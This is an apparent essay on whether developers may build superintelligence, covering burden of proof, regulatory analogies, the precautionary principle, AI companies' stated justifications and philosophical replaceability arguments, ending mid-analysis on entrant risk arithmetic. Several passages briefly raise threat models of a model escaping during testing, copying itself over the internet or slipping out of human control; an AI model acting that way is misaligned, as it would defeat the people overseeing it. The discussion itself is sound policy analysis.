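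The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the burden of proof should fall on developers. They cite Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, who reasoned in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it.

Even if the company has the burden of proving its model safe, it still needs to know the maximum risk allowed and how strong the proof must be.

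#### Absolute priority

Giving safety absolute priority means refusing any trade between risk and benefit. If that requires zero risk, it forbids everything, just as an absolute right against risk would forbid making toast. The company couldn't launch the model even if it cut the risk to one in a billion. It couldn't hold the model back either, if there were any chance that the model would have stopped a pandemic from wiping out humanity.

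A more workable version requires the company to do whatever makes a catastrophe least likely. Benefits would then matter only when the options were equally risky, so humanity would have to give up a cure for cancer to cut a one-in-a-billion risk in half. This version could also create a duty to build. If humanity faced a 3% risk of catastrophe without the model and a 1% risk with it, the company would have to launch it.

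The most defensible reading of "only if it is safe" is that the developer must show, before launching, that the risk is below a limit set by someone else. The developer must also keep reducing the risk wherever it can do so at little expense.

### What drug and nuclear regulators can check

Some industries already have to prove their products are safe enough before anyone uses them. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that the drug is safe and effective.

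In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence. She didn't know that the drug caused severe birth defects, and she didn't have to prove it was harmful before withholding approval. By the time doctors elsewhere discovered the danger, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

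The company has the burden of proof, but the agency weighs benefits against harms rather than demanding zero risk. It approves chemotherapy drugs that sometimes kill patients, because untreated cancer is more likely to kill them.

Nuclear regulators rely more on estimates of how often things fail. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, both should fail together about once in a million. They will fail together more often if one event can disable both, as when the 2011 tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at Fukushima.

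American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With one launch, the company in the example would run the same chance of disaster as a reactor at that benchmark does in about a century, but it would put eight billion lives at risk, far more than a reactor does.

Nobody could yet license superintelligence in the same way:

- There are no agreed tests. A cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after five years, but researchers have no accepted way to show that a system far more intelligent than they are will stay under control.
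- There are no failure rates. Engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but none on superintelligence.
- There is no regulator that can refuse to license a frontier model because of its launch risk. Druzin and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, before releasing it.

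Proof of safety before release might also come too late. A capable enough model, unlike an unreleased pill, could cause harm before its release if it escaped during testing or someone stole it. A developer might therefore need permission before training begins, when there is no finished system to test.

The nuclear industry didn't start with good failure statistics either. Power companies had been running reactors for nearly two decades before American researchers published the first full estimate of accident risks in 1975. Until then, regulators limited the possible damage by keeping reactors away from cities and requiring strong containment buildings. But distance wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence that could copy itself over the internet. Without a record of past failures or a reliable way to contain the damage, its developer would need other evidence of safety, such as an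 understanding of the system good enough to explain why it won't turn against people.

Until such evidence exists, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban. A pilot who can't tell whether there is fuel in the tank shouldn't take off, even if nobody has invented a fuel gauge, and the same reasoning applies to developers, though it may seem unfair to them. The rule also gives them a strong reason to pay for better tests.

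### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, places the burden on people who want to build superintelligence. It proposes a prohibition that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures.

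Signatories disagree about whether the proposal is a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell is partly right, because the prohibition could end, but his description leaves out the second condition, which would keep the prohibition in place if scientists were satisfied but the public still said no.

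The signatories also have different reasons. Hardin quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that, to advance safely towards superintelligence, scientists must learn to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which fits "only if it is safe". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", which is closer to "forbidden".

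Neither condition sets a maximum acceptable risk. If scientists agreed that the launch risk was 1%, some people might call that safe and others might call it outrageous. The conditions are also only a minimum for lifting the prohibition, so meeting both would not give anyone a duty to build superintelligence.

### Does international law already require caution?

Under the precautionary principle, people should not wait for certainty before guarding against serious harm. In 1991, Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, told climate negotiators that small island states couldn't wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". A year later, governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

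Lawyers disagree about how much the principle requires. On the weakest reading, it allows a state to regulate an uncertain danger. Stronger readings require the state to act, or require whoever creates the danger to prove that it is acceptable. Klotz thinks the principle shifts the burden of proof to people who want to build general AI but doesn't prohibit them from doing so.

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act on the risk of extinction from AI. The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have extended it to health, and they think it now covers dangerous technologies. They combine it with the right to life, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that duty to protect to a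 waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. States must regulate the licensing and supervision of such dangerous activities, so it would be strange not to require a licence for superintelligence.

This is a good argument for what the law should become, but a less reliable account of current law. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution is a general principle of international law. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. Human rights law also doesn't bind companies directly.

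The argument relies partly on a case in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers that rising seas might pose in 10 to 15 years, but the committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life. Even if the argument succeeds, the duty falls on governments, which could fulfil it by licensing AI rather than banning it.

### Caution can be dangerous too

The main objection to precaution is that doing nothing also carries risks. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a regulator who delays a heart drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them at risk of heart attacks. Slowing AI could likewise leave people without cures or help against an engineered pandemic.

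Klotz thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies that no generally intelligent species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, and that humans seem to invent new ways to destroy themselves faster than they learn to control these dangers. The second reply rests mostly on the past century, when people created several such dangers but also survived them. That record is too short to show whether more intelligence would make humanity safer.

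Druzin and colleagues also discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that governments should wait to regulate AI's existential risk until they know more, because that risk is disputed while AI's benefits are certain. But waiting helps only if governments learn enough to act before the damage occurs.

Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He accepts a large margin of safety against them, provided that regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve it. This supports regulating AI, but it doesn't fully answer his objection, because a pandemic that AI might have prevented is also a catastrophe of unknown probability.

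If both building advanced AI and waiting could lead to catastrophe, people have to compare how likely each catastrophe is and whether they could guard against it in some other way. That comparison gives some support to caution about AI. Governments can prepare for pandemics with vaccines and disease monitoring, without building superintelligence, but nobody has a reliable defence against a superintelligence that has escaped human control. The case for waiting is weaker if those other defences are poor, or if nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer.

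## How do developers justify building systems they consider dangerous?

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must warn investors about what might go wrong. Anthropic's warnings, filed in October 2026, included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had already written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that they would operate as if the risks of AI smarter than humans were existential.

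Both companies have kept building more capable models and have published their reasons. Some of these reasons would make building a duty, while others would only make it permissible. The companies often defend building as a lesser evil. Suppose Ana is bleeding and needs to get to a hospital. Tom has had three drinks, and the only other person with a car has had eight. Tom can admit that he is unfit to drive and still think he should take her, because otherwise the other person will. That justification no longer holds if an ambulance arrives.

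The developers rely on five main arguments, which they often run together.

### The benefits are too great to forgo

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives personal reasons for his urgency. His father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits.

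OpenAI's leaders gave the same kind of reason in 2023. They wrote that the upside of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is so great that it is neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing it for ever. Even someone who wants to wait 30 years for better safety research could easily accept this, because it only rules out a permanent stop.

This is the rescue argument again, so it also assumes that advanced AI would bring cures soon and that safer methods wouldn't bring most of them anyway. Amodei's forecast is easy to test, since it will have been wrong if most major diseases still have no cure in 2036 despite far more capable AI.

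The benefits of AI also do little to justify any one company's work on it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would presumably still find cures, perhaps a little later, so Anthropic can take credit only for the time it saves. Developers who say that advanced AI is coming anyway can't consistently deny this, because its benefits would then be coming anyway too.

### Advanced AI is coming anyway

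OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gives two reasons for building superintelligence. They believed that it would lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that because the rewards are huge, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying, stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail.

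They were only half right about the cost, because matching last year's best model gets cheaper each year, but building this year's best has become enormously expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, and inspecting a few giant companies is much easier than inspecting everyone who owns a computer. But as costs fall, smaller groups will eventually be able to build what only the giants can now, so inspectors would have to watch more people every year.

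Altman and his colleagues didn't think control was hopeless either. In the same post, they proposed an international agency that could inspect the largest AI projects, and they suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. If such a limit is enforceable, superintelligence needn't arrive as soon as somebody can build it. The argument that "it's coming anyway" is therefore more convincing about the next century than about the next five years. A decade-long halt verified by governments would refute the claim about the near future, but nobody has tried one.

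Anthropic's justification depends on whether powerful AI will be built anyway. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Even if that condition holds, it doesn't by itself excuse the builder, just as a looter isn't excused because somebody else would have emptied the shop.

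### Better us than someone worse

One justification is that if someone is going to build advanced AI, it matters who does. Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in May 2015, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, launched xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. The founders of all three companies hoped to make the race to build advanced AI safer, and their companies now compete in it.

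The argument works only if the careful builder replaces a careless one. In the example, the other man stays at home when Tom drives. If both drove, there would be two drunk drivers on the road instead of one, and if the other man hated coming second, he would drive faster. For the argument to hold, Anthropic must be more careful than its rivals and take customers, staff or influence from them without making them hurry. If its success had led them to build faster, that would count heavily against the argument.

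In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A developer should reason this way if it is building AI only to keep worse people from getting there first. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, does not include the promise.

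Amodei worries about governments as well as companies. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a serious reason to build it if the danger is tyranny, but a much weaker one if the danger is loss of control, since a system that obeys nobody is just as dangerous whichever country built it.

It also doesn't justify much haste if democracies have a comfortable lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei himself sees other ways to hold China back and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

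### Safety research needs the most capable models

The fullest statement of this argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models:

- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems that are close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge which is right.
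- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

The last reason is uncomfortable because it means building a system to find out whether anyone should have built it. Virologists face a similar problem when they make a virus spread more easily to learn how to defend against it. They may learn something valuable, but they need a very secure laboratory.

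Anthropic acknowledged that it must make every effort not to speed up the arrival of dangerous technology through research meant to make it safe, but said it couldn't let careful researchers fall far behind the frontier either. OpenAI's leaders likewise wrote in 2023 that their best safety work had come from their most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, add in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to test ideas and find mistakes.

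Amodei's September essay supports this argument for existing models but weakens it for the next ones. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, researchers could study today's models for years before they needed a more capable one. Amodei partly accepts this, as he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

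Researchers also don't have to own a model to study it. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and other developers could do the same for safety researchers. Anthropic would reply that somebody also has to build new safety methods into real products quickly, which outsiders can't do. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for having safety researchers inside the leading companies than for founding another one.

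This argument depends on the factual premise that researchers can't learn most of what they need to know from small models. The premise would be false if methods developed on small models kept working on large ones.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for Anthropic is that it makes other companies safer, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, so that ordinary competition pushes other companies to copy them. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better if Anthropic shares its risk analyses. Amodei stresses that the "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

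Responsible practices spread partly through competition for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts people.

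There is some evidence that rivals do follow. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Altman replied that this was a great idea and OpenAI would do the same. The software developer Manton Reece quoted the reply in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

It is less clear how much a practice like this achieves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that evaluators will either earn industry salaries paid by investors in the company they are checking, or earn so much less that they end up applying for jobs there. Karpf expects industry to capture independent monitors unless the government enforces the rules.

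Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist. Anthropic's example leads its rivals to adopt better safeguards, which cuts the risk to 8%. But the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety research, which raises the risk to 12%. Anthropic would then have made the world worse off, even if everything Amodei says about recruitment is true.

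Nobody can measure these two effects directly, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it. Amodei thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy. Mowshowitz disagrees. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little gain in getting others to match them while everyone races towards superintelligence. He also points out that a company can set an example without being in the lead, which Amodei concedes in a footnote.

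### Grim cosmic dice

For Amodei, the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He disagrees with people who talk as though building AI were like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

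Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed. Bostrom's formulas take the launch risk and the speed at which it falls as given, but both depend partly on what developers do. This means care can make AI safer, but it doesn't show that care can make AI safe enough. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and adds that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify the race to the top.

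Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's position is therefore a weak version of "only if it is safe", because it doesn't put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic would stop only if it became convinced that safety is impossible, so it keeps building when the evidence is unclear.

Anthropic's 2023 statement was stricter. It said the company should always act as if safety might be essentially unsolvable, in which case no one should develop very advanced AI, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. If so, Anthropic might not conclude that safe AI is impossible until it had already built something unsafe. Its promise to stop would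 be worth more if it named in advance the test results that would make it stop.

Saying that safe development is possible also sets a low bar, because work that can be done safely may not be when rival firms are rushing to finish first. Askell and Carlsmith come close to conceding this in the constitution, writing that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and they accept full responsibility for the company's actions regardless of its circumstances.

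Askell and Carlsmith regret the commercial pressure in AI development, but they aren't admitting wrongdoing. A surgeon who operates by torchlight in a war zone does nothing wrong just because a peacetime hospital would have proper lamps. It would be different if the surgeon were also helping to cut off the electricity. Anthropic competes for customers, chips and staff, so it adds to the commercial pressure they regret.

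### OpenAI's "imperative"

OpenAI's Charter put OpenAI's duty to humanity first and treated building AGI as one way to fulfil that duty. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. The Charter said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't give it enough influence. This argument is about effectiveness and doesn't imply that declining to build AGI would be wrong.

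In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They mention scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. Their core belief is that AI should give people more power over their own lives. They present this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence can surpass people.

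*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds, which nobody could pass without showing that there were enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman add that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

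These statements are consistent. A doctor can think it imperative to treat a patient and still refuse to exceed a safe dose. But Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to any that didn't. Until somebody settles those questions, the imperative requires OpenAI to keep building now, while the limit applies at some unspecified future point.

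OpenAI has also become more positive about competition. In 2018 it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. In the 2026 statement, Altman and Brockman say commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The two views are compatible, since competition can both spread power and make developers careless. But the newer view gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing, whereas its earlier fear was a reason to drop out in favour of a careful rival.

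### Musk, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems. When he launched xAI that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. In August 2026 he was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found this argument unpersuasive.

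Google DeepMind's researchers emphasize the benefits more. In April 2025 several of them, including co-founder Shane Legg, wrote that AGI could help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change. They also wrote that people must take even a small possibility of harm seriously and prevent it. Taken literally, that is the zero-risk standard, which would stop DeepMind from building anything.

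Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, he promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people. His own announcement described systems that have limits and tackle particular problems, which sounds more like narrower AI than superintelligence.

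### Duty, permission or lesser evil?

| Statement | Main reason for building | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Only leading developers have enough influence | Permission, with a duty to put humanity first |
| Anthropic, core views, 2023 | Safety research needs frontier models | Lesser evil |
| OpenAI, on governance, 2023 | A much better world, and stopping is too difficult | Permission, partly as a lesser evil |
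| Musk, on launching xAI, 2023 | A pause is unrealistic | Lesser evil |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Medicine, growth and climate | Permission, if developers prevent harm |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI that serves people | Permission, within limits |
| Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026 | Careful developers are better than careless ones | Lesser evil |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Great benefits, and authoritarian states must not be first | Permission, as long as safe AI is possible |
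| OpenAI, November 2026 | AI gives people more power over their lives | A duty to build smarter AI, but not beyond human control |

Only OpenAI's latest statement clearly claims a duty to build advanced AI, but Altman and Brockman don't explain in it why the duty would be OpenAI's rather than humanity's. Amodei comes close when he says that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits. But he also says Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI was impossible, so he can't believe in a duty to build AI regardless of the danger.

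Calling something a lesser evil brings obligations. Tom should ring for an ambulance before he starts the engine. Likewise, a developer who builds only because its rivals would otherwise build first ought to support an agreement that would restrain everyone. Amodei has called for laws to pace the whole industry, and Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. If they opposed such measures, it would be hard to believe that competition was their real reason for building.

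### Are developers fooling themselves?

People are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. AI developers have a lot to gain from concluding that they should build AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is central to the company's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and the rest of the industry. That may be true, but by this reasoning almost anything that makes money can count as serving the mission.

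Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and that Amodei's proposals for regulation would all benefit Anthropic. For example, they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. A rule that slows every company equally also benefits whichever one is ahead.

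Mowshowitz finds a more specific conflict in the October filing. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and said that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens one selfish motive, but people also want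 to be important and to believe their last decade of work was worthwhile. A founder who plans to give away billions also has an unselfish reason to want the company to be worth more.

OpenAI also once had a safeguard, a cap on investors' returns. In 2023 its leaders said the cap was meant to keep the company from being tempted to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

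None of this shows that the developers' arguments are wrong. A dentist who makes money from fillings may still be right that you have a cavity, but you would want to see the X-ray and perhaps ask a dentist who won't be doing the work. The motive matters most where outsiders have to take the developer's word. Anyone can check that Anthropic has rivals, but very few people can check whether it is more careful than they are, or whether good engineering would make the risk very small. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work on AI development might have biased its expectations of rapid progress, and the same work could just as easily bias its view of the danger.

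Some of what developers say appears to go against their interests. Telling investors that a product might end humanity seems unlikely to help sell shares, although cynics reply that anything so powerful also sounds valuable. Amodei also now wants the industry to slow down, though in 2023 he thought there was little point in doing so.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than statements. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Amodei says Anthropic has already given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, many times for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

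## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

Many of the developers' defences depend on what other people will do. If advanced AI is coming anyway, a company that stays out seems to give up its influence and prevent nothing. This is the replaceability argument, which in full runs roughly like this:

1. If I don't build this system, someone else will.
2. The outcome will then be at least as bad as if I had built it.
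3. It isn't wrong to do something if the outcome would be at least as bad without me.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to build it.

By Premise 2, a developer may mean that its taking part changes nothing, or that it makes the outcome less bad. If it changes nothing, the premise at most excuses building AI and gives the developer no reason to do it. If it makes the outcome less bad, the developer has a reason to build AI, perhaps even a duty, but it has to show that the outcome is in fact less bad.

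Premise 3 is false as a general rule. A contract killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would otherwise have hired another killer. But what other people would do sometimes matters. A doctor who wants boxing banned might still work at the ringside, because the fight would otherwise go ahead with a less careful doctor. Few people would blame her. AI developers fall between these cases, because they hope to reduce the harm, as the doctor does, but they also build the thing that might cause it.

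### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

An engineer at a frontier developer might think her work makes no difference because it is a tiny part of the whole. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper by imagining a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's bowl. The next week they come back, but this time each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, yet each bandit can now say he made no noticeable difference to anyone.

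Glover thought it absurd that the new method could make the theft acceptable. He concluded that when many small contributions add up to a harm, we should count each person's share of it, even if nobody would notice that share on its own.

One engineer's share of a harm can be large when the total harm is large. If 1,000 engineers build a model that adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 80,000 per engineer. An engineer could also claim a share of the lives the model saves, so this calculation doesn't settle whether she should take the job, but she can't treat her part as zero.

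She might also say that someone else would fill her post. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) addresses this excuse, which Glover's bandits do not. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a good excuse, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

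Parfit also imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to feel. Together, the torturers cause agony.

Suppose two reckless companies will each finish a dangerous system next year. On Parfit's account, both act wrongly, even though neither could prevent the danger by closing alone. His account is less helpful to a company deciding what to do, because people may be no safer if it closes and its rival doesn't. But the company does have a strong reason to seek an agreement with its rival, since together they can prevent the danger.

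Replacement is seldom perfect. An employer that loses its first choice hires its second choice, usually a bit later. An engineer who believes she is unusually good at making models more capable should therefore expect progress to be slightly slower without her. She also can't claim that her work adds no danger because someone else would do it, yet still makes AI safer, unless her replacement would work just as fast and take less care.

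Even a huge withdrawal might not gain much time, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a serious point in favour of the replaceability argument, although six months of safety research could be quite valuable.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, a selection from the 1973 book *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife has to work, which strains their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare, and the older man replies that the work will go on anyway. If George refuses, the older man says, the job will go to someone without his scruples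 who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George turns the job down, they hold him responsible for the eager man's extra research, because George could have prevented it. Williams calls this "negative responsibility" and argues that it threatens George's integrity, because George would have to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans changed which choice had the best consequences.

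Williams rejects the charge that George is just being squeamish and keeping his own hands clean at other people's expense. He says it treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings, whereas George takes it as a sign that the work is wrong. That is a fair answer, but integrity doesn't justify every refusal. Williams also imagines a traveller, Jim, who meets a captain about to have 20 captives shot. If Jim shoots one himself, the captain will free the rest. Williams accepts that Jim couldn't just say it was none of his business. If staying out of AI really made extinction more likely, it would be hard for a developer to say that either.

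A safety researcher offered a job at a frontier developer is in much the same position as George, since the company and the vacancy already exist. On Williams's view, she may turn the job down without proving that her refusal does any good. It doesn't follow that she would be wrong to accept, particularly if the job is to find faults in the company's models.

Unlike George, who would take a job that somebody else would have filled, a founder adds another laboratory. Williams considers whether George's choice might encourage others and dismisses the idea, partly because George isn't a public enough figure. But a well-known researcher who starts an AI company could encourage others, because investors and rivals will notice that even people who fear the technology have decided to build it.

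The older chemist's advice has modern supporters. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that well-funded organisations with worse aims will keep pursuing general AI anyway, so developers with better intentions shouldn't hold back too much. He points out that American scientists developed the atomic bomb for a similar reason, fearing that Germany would get it first.

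By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, left it, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Someone who builds AI only because of a dangerous rival should likewise keep checking whether that rival is still a threat.

### Professor Procrastinate

It makes sense to plan around other people's wrongdoing, for example by locking your front door, but it is less clear whether you should plan around your own.

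In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case of Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a book. Ideally he would accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never finish. If he declines, someone slightly less expert will review the book on time. Jackson and Pargetter held that he ought to decline, because what he should do now depends on what he would actually do later. Their opponents say he ought to accept, since he is able to write the review and laziness shouldn't excuse him from a duty.

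A founder might plan to build powerful AI and stop if it becomes too dangerous. The company could stop, just as the professor could write the review. But if it wouldn't stop once it had investors to repay and rivals close behind, Jackson and Pargetter's view implies that it shouldn't start. Their opponents could say that the founder ought to build and then stop, but they would still condemn one who built and carried on. An employee who joins a company intending to resign if things go badly faces the same problem. She should ask how likely she is to resign once her friends work there and most of her savings are in its shares.

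This also limits how developers can use predictions. A company can reasonably plan around its rivals' recklessness, but it can't excuse its own by treating it as a fact it can't change.

### When does a careful entrant lower the risk?

The claim that a careful company makes the outcome less bad is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the existing developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company enters, it has a 40% chance of taking the lead, in which case the risk is only 10%. Otherwise a rival leads, at a risk of r. The total risk is then

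0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × r = 4% + 0.6r

This is below 20% only if r is below about 26.7%. So everything depends on how much the newcomer makes its rivals hurry:

| Risk if a rival leads | Total risk with the entrant | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 14.8% | Better |
| 20% | 16% | Better |
| 25% | 19% | Slightly better |
| 26.7% | 20% | No difference |
| 30% | 22% | Worse |

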